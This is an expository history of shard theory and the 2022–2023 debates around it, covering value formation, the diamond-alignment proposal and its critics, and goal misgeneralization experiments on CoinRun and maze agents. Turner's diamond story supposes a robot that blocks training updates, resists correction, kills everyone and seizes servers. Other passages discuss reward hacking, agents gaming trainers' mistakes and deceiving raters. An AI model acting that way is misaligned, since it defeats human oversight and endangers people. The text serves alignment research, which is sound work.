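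The July essays made the case for studying how people acquire values and argued that genes can't specify those values directly. Pope's essay on evolution followed in August, and *The shard theory of human values*, the main statement of the theory, came out in September. Later essays, published through December, turned to the design of AI systems. One proposed a way to train an AI to value diamonds.

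Turner conceded that "shard theory" can mean either an account of human values or an attempt to work out how values form in deep learning. He also said that his claim about reward doesn't predict separate, context-dependent influences inside a network trained with PPO. A reader can therefore accept the July essay while doubting that shards exist.

### How a baby comes to value juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to like juice. The baby is born with a simple circuit that triggers reward when it tastes sugar. At first it has no concept of juice and no plans. It waves its arms, happens to grab a pouch of juice, and gets some in its mouth. Credit assignment strengthens whatever produced the movement, and after enough repetitions the baby reflexively grabs and drinks juice when it sees it in front of it.

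Meanwhile, the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see, hear and feel next. This gives the baby a rough model of the world, in which objects continue to exist when they are out of sight. Suppose the baby happens to turn round and sees juice behind it. The sight sets off the reflex, and the reward that follows strengthens the turn as well as the grab. Over time, the baby learns to turn round when its model places juice behind it. The habit now depends on where the baby believes the juice is, and no longer only on what it can see.

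The same process can produce rudimentary planning. The baby can already predict the effects of its own movements, so reinforcement can strengthen a rule such as "if this movement will bring juice into view, make it". By this stage Pope and Turner speak of a juice shard. They expect most shards to be about things in the world model, such as juice, rather than the taste of sugar or the reward itself.

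Other shards form alongside it. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a news item on Pope and Turner's essay, describes a person whose reward circuitry responds to a friend's smile. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke, and the person acquires a friendship shard.

A child with both shards may turn towards the juice, then back to the friend, then towards the juice again. Dithering of this kind earns little reward, so learning should favour a planner that settles on one course of action. Pope and Turner describe the shards as *bidding* for plans. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the bids add up:

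| Plan | Juice shard | Friendship shard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and drink juice alone | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Stay with the friend | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fetch juice and bring it back | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The child fetches the juice and comes back. If the child has just had a drink and the juice shard's bids fall to a quarter of their size, staying put wins by 2.5 to 2. Pope and Turner didn't specify any such arithmetic. They also thought that most shards were optimizers only in the weak sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is. LessWrong's topic page, *Shard Theory*, adds that large networks might contain shards clever enough to negotiate with each other. Failed or shifting bargains between them might explain why people act against their own better judgement, or change their values after moral reflection.

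### Genes, learning and heritability

This story depends on three assumptions that Pope and Turner make about the brain: most of its circuits start out locally random, it learns by predicting its own inputs, and it also learns by reinforcement. "Locally" random means that genes can lay out the brain's regions without specifying what each region will learn. Byrnes compares the cortex to an image-recognition network before training, whose designer has fixed which layers connect to which but left the strengths of the connections random.

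Turner argued that genes therefore can't hard-code most human values. To hard-code a fear of death, the genome would have to connect the neurons that represent death to the circuits for fear. But a child learns the concept of death from experience, and the neurons that come to represent it probably differ from one person to the next, so the genome can't specify which ones to connect. It can hard-code a response to sugar on the tongue because taste receptors are in a predictable place.

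In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory was close to a "blank slate" view, which decades of research on heredity had refuted. *Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for. Miller cited an analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 49% and growing up in the same family usually made little difference. The heritability of political values is about 40%. The influence of genes also does not fade after birth. Miller put the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood.

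These figures are compatible with people learning values through inherited reward circuits, though they are evidence against the view that upbringing alone determines values. Suppose the strength of a child's attachment to company is $V = s \times n$, where $s$ is an inborn sensitivity to smiles and $n$ is the number of rewarding encounters. Two children with 100 encounters each and sensitivities of 0.5 and 1 have attachments of 50 and 100. If every child in a population has the same number of encounters, the heritability of the attachment is 100%, even though every child learned it.

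Pope replied that, at a rough guess, genes account for half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said shard theory was about how values form and ruled out only extreme genetic determinism. Byrnes thought we should expect heritability to rise with age, because people with similar reward circuits gradually find their way to similar lives, but a sheltered child may not meet the ideas that appeal to them until adulthood.

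Miller also objected that Turner's argument proves too much. Genes can build a heart without access to the finished organ, because natural selection keeps whichever variants happen to build better hearts. Selection could keep variants that build a fear of death in the same way. Turner agreed that evolution had selected for people who avoid dying, and denied only that it could have done so by wiring up the concept of death. That concept, unlike a heart or a blink reflex, doesn't develop in much the same place in everyone.

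That answer saves the claim about wiring but makes the theory less useful to AI developers. If evolution found indirect ways to make people fear death or love their children, these values may depend heavily on the details of the reward circuits, which the group called crude. Byrnes said he wouldn't have used that word. He guessed that describing the circuits would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. He also considered it an open question which innate rewards lead to particular social attitudes. Without knowing that, developers can't copy the innate rewards that lead people to be kind.

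### People as evidence about AI

Turner and Pope argued that researchers had neglected the best available evidence on alignment, which comes from people. People are the only known generally intelligent agents that have values and often care about others. Each person acquires those values through learning driven partly by reward, and most don't become wireheaders. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), described shard theory as a way of looking for what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

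The group claimed that people are largely misaligned with their reward circuits. An early statement was titled *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values*. On this view, people love their friends, and not merely the reward friends bring, because learning failed to make reward their goal. A reader objected that similar conditions could produce many different sets of values, and that a world arranged to satisfy one set might be terrible by the standards of another. One of Pope's collaborators replied that the two of them wanted to learn enough about how human values form to produce chosen values in a machine, not to imitate evolution and hope for the best.

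That reply explains the purpose of the research but doesn't answer the objection. We know from human beings that a learning process *can* produce concern for others, but we can't infer from them how many of the possible reward functions and upbringings would do so, because nearly all people have similar reward circuits and grow up among other people. As Byrnes pointed out, developers do have one advantage over parents, because they choose an AI's reward function and can trigger the reward whenever they like, while parents can't directly control a child's reward centre. But children are born with circuits that respond to smiles, and developers have to supply some equivalent for an AI.

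### Pope's case against the evolutionary analogy

Yudkowsky had compared AI training to evolution in *AGI Ruin*, and Pope replied in August 2022 with *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*. Pope accepted that evolution had failed to make people pursue genetic fitness but thought this was very weak evidence about AI.

Pope argued mainly that evolution never acted directly on anyone's values. It shaped genes, which specify a learning process and reward circuits, and those shape a person's values in a particular environment. Once all three are known, evolution provides no further information about what that person will value. Gradient descent adjusts an AI's network directly, much as learning adjusts a brain. A genome also has far fewer parameters than a brain or a large network, and he thought the number of parameters strongly affects how a system learns. He built on the work of Byrnes, who in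 *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* had questioned the idea that an outer search would invent an AI's learning algorithm from scratch, as evolution invented the brain's.

Pope added that there are billions of people to learn from, while humans evolved only once. People vary in their circuits and experiences, so they cover more of the possible learning processes than a single evolutionary history does, and researchers can study them now instead of guessing at conditions hundreds of thousands of years ago. The number of people overstates the evidence, though, because they share much the same reward circuits. Studying a billion of them can reveal a lot about human learning but far less about a system with different reward circuits.

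Pope's best argument is that evolution could not have made humans value inclusive genetic fitness. No ancestral human had the concept, so nobody could come to value it. People therefore didn't vary in how much they valued it, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary. Pope quotes Turner as saying that a person who never thinks about fitness can never form a shard around it. That claim relies on the view of credit assignment that Turner corrected in November, but the conclusion about fitness still holds, because our ancestors had no concept of fitness that learning could have attached to their decisions.

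Pope's argument is a good reply to anyone who treats evolution's failure as typical. It is not clearly reassuring, because the reason evolution failed doesn't apply to reward in a language model. Pretraining gives a model the concept of reward, so by Pope's reasoning the model could come to value reward. It could also come to value honesty and human welfare, which appear throughout its training text too. Pope said that people usually value things that are easy to form concepts of. A reader replied that some people care deeply about doing what is right, a concept philosophers still dispute, and asked how an AI would learn to value the correct version.

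Pope gave rough weights to his sources of evidence on how training objectives relate to learned goals. He gave about 60% to human learning, about 4% to evolution, and the remaining 36% to everything else, including economics, ecology and results from machine learning. He called the estimate "not very deeply considered". In a later edit, he wrote that he had learned more deep learning theory and now gave much more weight to current results in machine learning.

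Pope explicitly did not conclude that inner alignment is easy. He gave the example of a button that would maximize a person's reward but also kill a beloved relative. Most people would refuse to press it, which shows that they are not aligned with their reward. He took more comfort from the way people's values reflect what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs doesn't want a future without them, and Pope doubted that great power would change this. But nobody has seen a person with that much power, and he conceded that many people would harm themselves by recklessly modifying their own minds. Pope later extended the argument from values to capabilities in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023).

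One version of the evolutionary comparison is compatible with Pope's account. If evolution produced the reward circuits and learning produced the rest, evolution's counterpart is the AI developer who writes the reward function. People with those circuits went on to invent contraception, professional sport and social media. An AI trained on the developer's reward function might also do things that badly surprise the developer.

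### How much of the theory can researchers test?

On 19 December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, broke shard theory down into nine theses and assessed each. He sympathized with much of it and praised the group's ambition. His main complaint was that nobody had defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding one in a network. The group hadn't specified what form shards' bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how a planner combines the bids.

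A defender of the theory had written under Udell's overview that people can't explain any behaviour they like by saying that "a shard made me do it". Shards have to come from past reinforcement and become active in particular contexts, which rules out some behaviour. For example, an agent that reinforcement has never led towards red objects shouldn't seek them out. But researchers who can't identify a shard independently can always explain an awkward result by proposing another one. Chan suggested looking for shards inside small trained agents, and Turner later did something similar.

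Two of the theses make stronger predictions. One is that an agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences and relatively little on the design of its network. The other is that developers can learn to steer those values reliably through the schedule of rewards. Chan doubted both. He trained four small networks on the same arithmetic task, with the same data and settings, and varied only the random starting point. All four represented numbers as combinations of waves, but they used different frequencies. Three had four main frequencies and the other had three. Chan thought that if chance has that much influence on how a network adds, controlling its values through rewards would be hard in practice. The experiment is suggestive at most, because networks can compute the same answers in different ways, and networks with the same values might also differ internally.

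Like Christiano, Chan expected training to select for something close to reward-seeking, especially as tasks grow more varied. Borrowing a comparison from Rohin Shah, he said that treating reward as the agent's target is like using Newtonian mechanics, which is wrong in detail but a decent first approximation.

Turner answered with an analogy about a gunsmith who understands natural selection but not biology. The gunsmith reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would have an enormous advantage, and concludes that wolves will evolve them. He is right about the advantage, but no series of mutations leads to a rifle. As in his reply to Christiano, Turner was asking how training would produce an agent that seeks reward. The analogy is fair as a general warning, but a pretrained model that already understands its evaluators is much closer to seeking reward than a wolf is to evolving a rifle.

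Byrnes suggested that developers would notice reward hacking and change the training setup to avoid it. Chan replied that they would have to judge the results by a second measure, so the whole process would select for doing well on both the reward and that measure. Turner thought the developers' selection was weak. Training twelve versions and keeping the best provides at most about 3.6 bits of selection. That is too little to produce a rare and complicated motive, although it could easily pick out one that several of the versions already had.

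In the same discussion, Turner gave a roughly 2–5% chance that agents end up deciding *primarily* on the basis of reward, or something very close to it. But he thought there was about a 60% chance that they would care about reward for its own sake to some extent, as he believed people do. These odds are consistent with his July essay, where he denied only that agents would value reward "intrinsically and primarily", but they leave much more room for reward-seeking than the essay's title suggests.

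### From shards to a planning agent

Richard Ngo later complained that shard theory was "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thought it mostly restated what many machine learning researchers already assumed, that a neural network is a collection of rules of thumb. For him, the interesting question was how such rules combine into an agent that pursues goals. A person might, for instance, start with separate habits of kindness towards friends, strangers and animals, and end up as a utilitarian who judges every action by its total effect on welfare. Ngo thought the group neglected this question because it was so determined to refute the picture of a rational maximizer.

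Another critic considered the theory an improvement on earlier models but thought it left out a central step. It begins with shards as simple as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", but later describes shards that have beliefs and desires of their own and negotiate with each other. The critic objected that this doesn't explain how a bundle of reflexes becomes a planner, because each shard would have to undergo the same change.

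In reply, Turner pointed to the passage about the baby who learns to turn round for juice. That passage is a partial answer, because it explains how the baby learns one useful movement but not how it learns to compare plans it has never tried. Turner agreed that there was "a substantial gap" and said he had been trying to write out how planning by shards might work.

Chan's summary contains a toy model of what happens once some shards can plan. In it, each shard has a score, and the agent follows one shard at a time, with probabilities given by the softmax rule. A health shard that plans ahead can steer the agent away from sweet shops, so that a candy shard gets no reinforcement. If the two start with equal scores and the health shard's score rises by 0.5 each time the agent acts on it, six such gains raise its probability from 50% to about 95%. Shards that plan would then take over from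 those that don't. But the model assumes that a planning shard already exists, and how one forms still needs explaining.

The gap between reflexes and planning matters for AI risk because only an agent that plans can scheme, resist correction or protect its values from further training. What such an agent does depends on which of its early shards survive and how they combine. Shard theory gives a plausible account of where those shards come from, but it doesn't yet support a prediction about whether the resulting planner will be kind or dangerous.

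Turner did not finish the theory. He told Ngo that he "got stuck and burned out" before getting past the introductory material. He had failed to communicate many of his intuitions, and he felt "gaslit" by people who said that everyone already knew these ideas, or claimed to have invented them, but didn't seem to understand them. More theory also came to seem less important to him, because he hadn't yet confirmed even his basic suspicion that real networks develop several shards for different situations. He largely stopped posting and turned to experiments.

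## October to December 2022: the diamond proposal and Nate Soares's answer

Before he turned to experiments, Turner worked through a complete example of how developers might use shard theory. His October 2022 essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* described how fairly ordinary training could produce an AI that cares about diamonds while it is simple and still cares about them once it is intelligent enough to take over the world. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a reply on 13 October. Their exchange was the first detailed test of whether alignment becomes easier once people stop treating reward as the agent's goal.

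### Why diamonds?

Researchers at MIRI had posed the original puzzle years earlier, which was to design an AI that reliably makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond is carbon in a particular arrangement, so the puzzle avoids the difficulty of specifying what people value. It also allows unlimited computing power. The researchers hoped that a solution would show how to direct an AI at any chosen feature of the world. Yudkowsky had complained in *AGI Ruin* that nobody knew how to direct an AI at anything beyond its own sense data and rewards.

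Turner set himself an easier task than building an AI that maximizes diamonds. His AI only has to make a great many of them, and the plan could succeed even if the AI killed everyone, because the exercise tests only whether the trainers can instill the value they intended. He expected to be wrong about many details, and he thought advanced AI was more likely to come from language models than from the robot he described.

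### The training story

In training, a large network first learns to predict images, text and other data, and then to imitate people moving around in simulations. The data contain more diamonds than usual, and some of the people walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner assumes that the network will form a concept of diamond much like the human one, because he expects different learners to arrive at similar natural categories.

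The trainers then give the network a robot body and train it with a policy gradient method, rewarding it for approaching a diamond. Sometimes they replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object or some other small object, and penalize the robot for approaching that. The sapphire rules out "approach gems", the white object rules out "approach shiny things", and so on. Turner assumes the easiest change that fits all these cases is to connect the network's concept of diamond to its existing ability to walk towards things. He also assumes that the robot doesn't yet know about its training, so it can't behave well just to protect other goals. The result is a simple diamond shard: if a diamond is nearby, approach it.

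In the third stage, the robot plays chess, solves harder and harder mazes and does other demanding tasks, with a diamond at the end of each. Turner expects it to acquire shards for games and for gaining power too, but he thinks the diamond shard will grow most because diamonds accompany every reward. He allows that a shard for reward itself could also form, but expects it to stay weak because he thinks the robot will come to value diamonds before it understands its training. The trainers also penalize the robot for taking two certain diamonds and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so that it learns to want more diamonds and not just some. This stage depends on the assumption that training will build on a value that already works instead of replacing it with a newer concept that matches the rewards slightly better.

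Eventually the robot understands how updates change it and prevents those that would make it care less about diamonds, like the agent in Turner's July essay that refuses to wirehead. It might briefly set its own learning rate to zero or restore an earlier copy of itself. Meanwhile it kills everyone and takes over the world's server farms. Its shards then settle their conflicts by agreeing on a single set of goals, in which diamonds get the largest share.

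For this to work, the diamond shard must dominate before the robot begins to reflect on itself, and must keep its meaning afterwards. Turner listed the second condition as an open question. A robot that wants to be near diamonds may discover that it is a program running across many servers, and it's unclear what "near" would then mean to it. The trainers also have to get the value right before the robot begins to reflect, because after that it will resist correction.

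### Soares's objections and Turner's replies

Soares praised the proposal for being concrete but doubted that it would work. He argued first that training on diamonds alone would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. If the trainers add tasks that require thought, the rewards will also reinforce other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his proposal already included demanding tasks, and he agreed that the robot would acquire other shards. He thought pretraining would give it roughly human skills, which reinforcement learning could then combine more effectively than people do. He admitted that his method would need a lot of data. Developers have since made pretrained models far more capable by training them on varied tasks with policy gradients, so Turner's route to a capable agent now looks plausible, though this doesn't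 show which goals such an agent would have.

Soares's second objection was that even a robot with a diamond-like goal would probably have the wrong one. It might care about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why it would want these *instead of* diamonds rather than *as well as* diamonds. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly and called this one of the main ways his plan could fail. But he thought simple changes to the training might fix it, so he considered it a research question rather than a fatal flaw.

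The third objection, about reflection, was the most serious. Soares pointed out that most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one at a time, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or less about the people in front of them. A person may also greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet side with the unease on reflection. Soares saw no reason to expect a robot with many conflicting shards to settle on diamonds.

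Turner answered that a robot that makes its decisions mainly by counting diamonds won't adopt new goals that it expects to produce no diamonds. He also distinguished desires that directly oppose each other from desires that only compete for materials. Kindness may lead a person to get rid of the pleasure they take in mocking people, but a robot that wants both diamonds and staples can divide its materials between them.

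This is a good reply if the diamond shard is in control when the bargaining starts, which was Turner's condition. But a shard that controls most everyday behaviour may have little influence over reflection. A commenter suggested that curiosity or the desire for power might have more influence, because these would be closely tied to the robot's planning. The robot might then treat its attraction to diamonds as an urge to plan around, the way people treat a craving for ice cream. Turner had already granted that a shard must take part in reflection to survive, and he still considered Soares's worry legitimate.

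Other readers argued about whether human history supports Soares. One pointed out that people still have children, although evolution gave them separate desires, such as for sex and for their children's safety, rather than a single desire to spread their genes. Another replied that people have fewer children as education and incomes rise, and that contraception lets them have sex without reproducing. If each generation has too few children to replace itself, its descendants will eventually disappear. So far, these desires still lead people to have children, but fewer than before. This is evidence that goals which reliably led to one result can stop doing so when circumstances change, but it tells us little about a robot whose goal is already the result itself.

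Finally, Soares objected that making some diamonds isn't maximizing them. He thought that even if Turner's method worked a little, it would teach researchers nothing about how to aim an idealized mind at a target. Turner replied that he had never claimed to solve the maximization problem. He had written in the original essay that the AI needn't maximize diamonds, and in December he added a more prominent note saying so. He thought that minds naturally develop several values, that an agent devoted to a single quantity would be extremely hard to build, and that MIRI had chosen the wrong problem. He compared his proposal to advising someone to use deep learning for image recognition, which is good advice even from a person who can't explain what the trained network does. This is a fair defence of practical methods, but anyone can check whether a network recognizes images, and nobody could safely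 check what Turner's robot would do once it was able to take over the world.

### Wentworth's convincing fakes

John Wentworth, who had supervised Team Shard, thought most of the individual steps in Turner's story were right. But he said the story had a fatal flaw, which was that the trainers would make mistakes. If they sometimes reward the robot for approaching a convincing fake, a robot that approaches whatever its trainers *take for* a diamond will get more reward than one that approaches only diamonds. Turner's sapphires and chairs can't prevent this, because the trainers can penalize only the fakes they recognize. Turner hadn't explained why the robot wouldn't learn to game the specification.

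This is Christiano's objection applied to a particular plan. Pope replied that it is very difficult for a learning system to work out the hidden process behind its rewards. Wentworth answered that the robot needn't model the whole process, only some simple pattern in the trainers' mistakes. He cited a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to hover in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

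Turner and Wentworth also disagreed about how much damage a few mistaken rewards would do. Turner expected the damage to be roughly proportional to how often the mistakes occurred, while Wentworth expected the rule that best fits the rewards to gain weight exponentially. Suppose the trainers reward 500 approaches, ten of them to fake diamonds. If every rewarded approach strengthens a rule by the same amount, "approach apparent diamonds" ends up about 2% stronger than "approach diamonds". If each fake instead doubles the relative weight of "approach apparent diamonds", that rule ends up about a thousand times stronger. Neither had evidence for his view. Wentworth later said that his argument didn't depend on exponential growth, since he had several other reasons to expect that rewarding a proxy would produce an agent that cares about the proxy.

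Pope thought the robot would probably acquire both shards, along with many others for slightly different ideas of a diamond. Turner found this encouraging, because the more shards there are bargaining, the more likely it is that at least one of them is the intended one. Wentworth worried that the shards would have similar faults, so that one clever action could satisfy all of them without producing a diamond. More shards help only if one of them is about real diamonds and has enough influence to affect what the robot does.

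Wentworth also noticed that the trainers reward the robot for approaching diamonds but never for making any. It might therefore want only to be near them, or even dislike diamonds that are far away. He suggested rewarding it whenever the amount of diamond in its surroundings increases. Turner agreed that trainers could add this, though he expected a robot that wanted to acquire diamonds to think of making them anyway.

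Wentworth said such faults are much easier to spot by first asking what would happen if the agent optimized its reward. Turner rejected that question but accepted the similar question of whether the trainers are directly rewarding the behaviour they want. He also conceded that trainers might need a lot of skill to give good rewards in the situations the robot actually meets, and said the discussion had left him a little more worried. Wentworth had shown that asking which behaviour would earn the most reward is very informative even for someone who rejects the idea that agents want reward.

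In January 2023 another critic argued that aligning an AI through shards would require "magic", meaning things researchers still had to work out. Developers must choose an architecture, data and a schedule of rewards, and the method is easy only if it works for most plausible choices. There may be a "Goldilocks zone" in which an agent learns roughly what its trainers intend, but nobody had shown that it exists or how to find it. A defender of the approach doubted that the good choices form a narrow zone with failure on either side. The objection doesn't refute Turner's claim, which was only that his story didn't seem "fundamentally blocked", but it does show that this claim is far from a reason to expect success.

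### Does a reward function have to be right everywhere?

On 2 December Turner published *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, which gave the reasoning behind the diamond story. He criticized a strategy in which developers find an objective that captures what they want, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about it. The strategy requires what he called *robust grading*, meaning that the objective must give the right score to every plan the AI could think of, including plans it designs to fool the objective.

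Turner considered an AI that wants a high score from an evaluator, such as a simulated expert who predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. This AI cares about the predictions, not the diamonds. Suppose it can choose among a million plans, ten of which the expert wildly overrates. An AI that picked plans at random would choose one of the ten about once in 100,000 tries, but one that searches for the highest score would choose one every time. Turner was 95% confident that any such objective would have flaws of this kind. He thought an AI that wants diamonds would have no reason to look for such flaws, just as someone who wants to spend time with friends doesn't look for a way to be fooled into thinking they have.

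Turner therefore compared reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Likewise, a reward function can be useful in training even if a superintelligent AI maximizing it would be disastrous. He added that the rewards late in training may not matter at all, because a sufficiently intelligent AI could block any updates it didn't want.

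Turner also returned to the group's argument that human values come from an inner alignment failure, and added that the human reward system would be a terrible thing to maximize. He described a woman with an electrode in her brain who stimulated herself for whole days and neglected her family and her hygiene. Although this argument takes up a large part of his essay, he guessed that the evidence from people amounts to only about one bit against the strategy, enough to move someone from even odds to two to one against it.

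Turner's argument against robust grading is strong when the AI's goal is the evaluator's score, but it doesn't show that training won't produce such an AI. If the trainers' mistakes favour a robot that pursues their approval, as Wentworth feared, the robot will look for flaws in their judgement even if nobody intended it to.

One commenter accepted that developers needn't worry about bizarre inputs that an AI would find only by searching for them, such as a sequence of flashing lights that makes it enjoy kicking puppies. But the commenter thought the reward had to be right in the new but ordinary situations that training will constantly produce. For example, if the robot hides a diamond where the trainers' sensors can't detect it, it should still get its reward. Turner wasn't sure even this was necessary. He replied that getting the rewards right in the situations an AI actually experiences,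 until it can manage its own training, is "extremely different" from getting them right in every imaginable situation.

He was right that this is a much smaller task, but it gets harder as the agent becomes more capable, because the agent helps determine which situations arise. For example, a language model that writes long reports for busy raters has many more chances to deceive people than a robot in a maze does.

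The commenter also questioned whether an agent could protect its values from a long series of small mistakes. A person may resist heroin because its effects are obvious, yet gradually adopt new political opinions as the surrounding culture changes, without noticing a conflict. The commenter had little faith in any plan that points an AI at the right concept once and leaves it there, and expected that the AI would also have to want human feedback. Turner agreed that it is generally better to reward good behaviour and penalize bad behaviour, but denied that the reward function has to express everything the developers want.

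### Do early values last?

The diamond story depends most on *path dependence*, the idea that what a network learns first affects what it learns later. A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* doubted that this effect would be strong in very large networks. Each update changes such a network only slightly, so its behaviour may depend on roughly the sum of all the updates, which is the same in any order. The commenter acknowledged that larger networks also train on more data, which might restore the effect, but thought it too good to be true that path dependence would work exactly as alignment requires.

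Turner replied that in reinforcement learning the agent's behaviour determines which rewards it gets, so early habits can matter even if each update is small, as with the trash robot that never presses its reward button. This answer works for experiences an agent can avoid, but a robot whose trainers keep showing it convincing fakes will learn from them regardless of its early habits.

Turner thought researchers could study the early stages of his story in existing systems by checking whether a network has a concept of diamond and whether that concept influences its decisions. He cited research showing that different image-recognition networks learned the same examples in a similar order, which suggested that researchers might learn about larger networks from small ones. Neither he nor Soares could test the later stages, because in 2022 no AI understood its own training well enough to protect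 its values or bargain over them. In his December essay, Turner said he would become more pessimistic about his approach if thinking of reward as a chisel hadn't led him to any new, experimentally confirmed findings within about a year.

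## 2023: experiments on a maze-solving network

The group's first experimental findings came in March 2023 from a small neural network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. Turner's team got the network from Lauro Langosco and others, who had been studying how an agent can get a correct reward throughout training and still end up pursuing the wrong thing.

### Coins, cheese and keys

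For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on simple video games. The levels are randomly generated, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing them. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged the obstacles, so it had kept its skills in the new levels without pursuing the intended goal.

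An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. In the later test *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent sometimes went past the coin and jumped up and down at the far end forever.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other games:

- A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for this kind of test to Evan Hubinger.
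- An agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent got reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. With twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for, and sometimes tried to reach the ones in the on-screen display of its inventory.

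The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, and their definition is about behaviour. They compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through a new environment. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other is that it is a mere "device" following fixed rules. The first has probability

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

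where $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each reward function. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent gets little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than the corresponding $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location came out as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999, while one that got stuck scored 0.07. The calculation is impractical for larger games. It also doesn't reveal whether the network represents a goal internally.

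PPO also trains a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun the critic's estimate rose near the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic was therefore predicting reward from the wall instead of the coin, and the policy was following yet another feature.

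These results support Turner's definitional claim that training on a reward doesn't by itself make the reward an agent's goal. They also show how much small differences in reward can matter. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, even though running to the end could have lost it reward only in those levels. That fits Christiano's view that training tends to find whatever earns slightly more. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the training coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent seek coins anywhere. The maze agent, by contrast, kept using location as a guide until the region where its cheese appeared in training was quite large.

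### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Langosco's team had trained fifteen maze-solving networks, varying the size of the region where the cheese could appear. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project supervised by Turner, mainly studied the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top right 5×5 squares. This network has 3.5 million parameters, sees the whole maze as a small colour image, and had learned to reach the cheese reliably in training. The researchers chose it partly because it misgeneralized when the cheese was elsewhere, with the mouse it controlled sometimes going to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

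To find out what decided this, they looked at *decision squares*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. They ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs that posed a real choice. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when:

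1. the cheese was close to the top right corner in a straight line;
2. the walk from the decision square to the cheese was short;
3. the cheese was close to the decision square in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the walk.

The third result interested Turner most, and he had proposed testing for it before the project began. Discounting depends only on the number of steps, so a mouse that maximized discounted reward would ignore its straight-line distance from the cheese. But the evidence that this distance matters is weak. Removing it from the model lowers accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues also checked thirteen of the fifteen networks, and the effect had the expected direction in nine, disappeared in three and reversed in one.

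The first result is much stronger, since accuracy falls to 75.9% without it. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and in another it did not make a two-square detour for cheese further away. In shard theory's terms, cheese near the corner activates the cheese shard more strongly because it resembles the situations in which the mouse was rewarded. But the network may simply be worse at finding its way to cheese in places where it never trained, which would also fit the statistics.

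An earlier write-up, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, included a fourth factor whose effect ran in an unexpected direction. A reader warned that the distances were too closely correlated for the individual effects to be reliable. The team reran the analysis and concluded that the fourth factor was a statistical artefact, while the other three held up.

Turner pointed out in the comments that the network had learned to go to the corner, even though doing so doesn't maximize reward when the cheese can be anywhere in a 5×5 region. He thought this refuted very confident versions of the claim that training selects for goals that maximize reward. It does refute the idea that each learned goal must maximize reward on its own. But a mouse that heads for the corner and then goes to any cheese nearby gets all the available reward in training, so selection for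 higher reward would not change its behavior.

### Redirecting the mouse

The team then examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes for a given image. About halfway through the network, these form 128 grids, or *channels*, of 16×16 numbers each, for a total of 32,768. The researchers moved the cheese around and found eleven channels whose high values followed it.

To check that these channels carried the cheese's location, they replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. This should have made little difference when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, it changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square 11% of the time in that case, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the location of the cheese. The contrast was weaker than the team had expected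 when averaged over every square in the maze.

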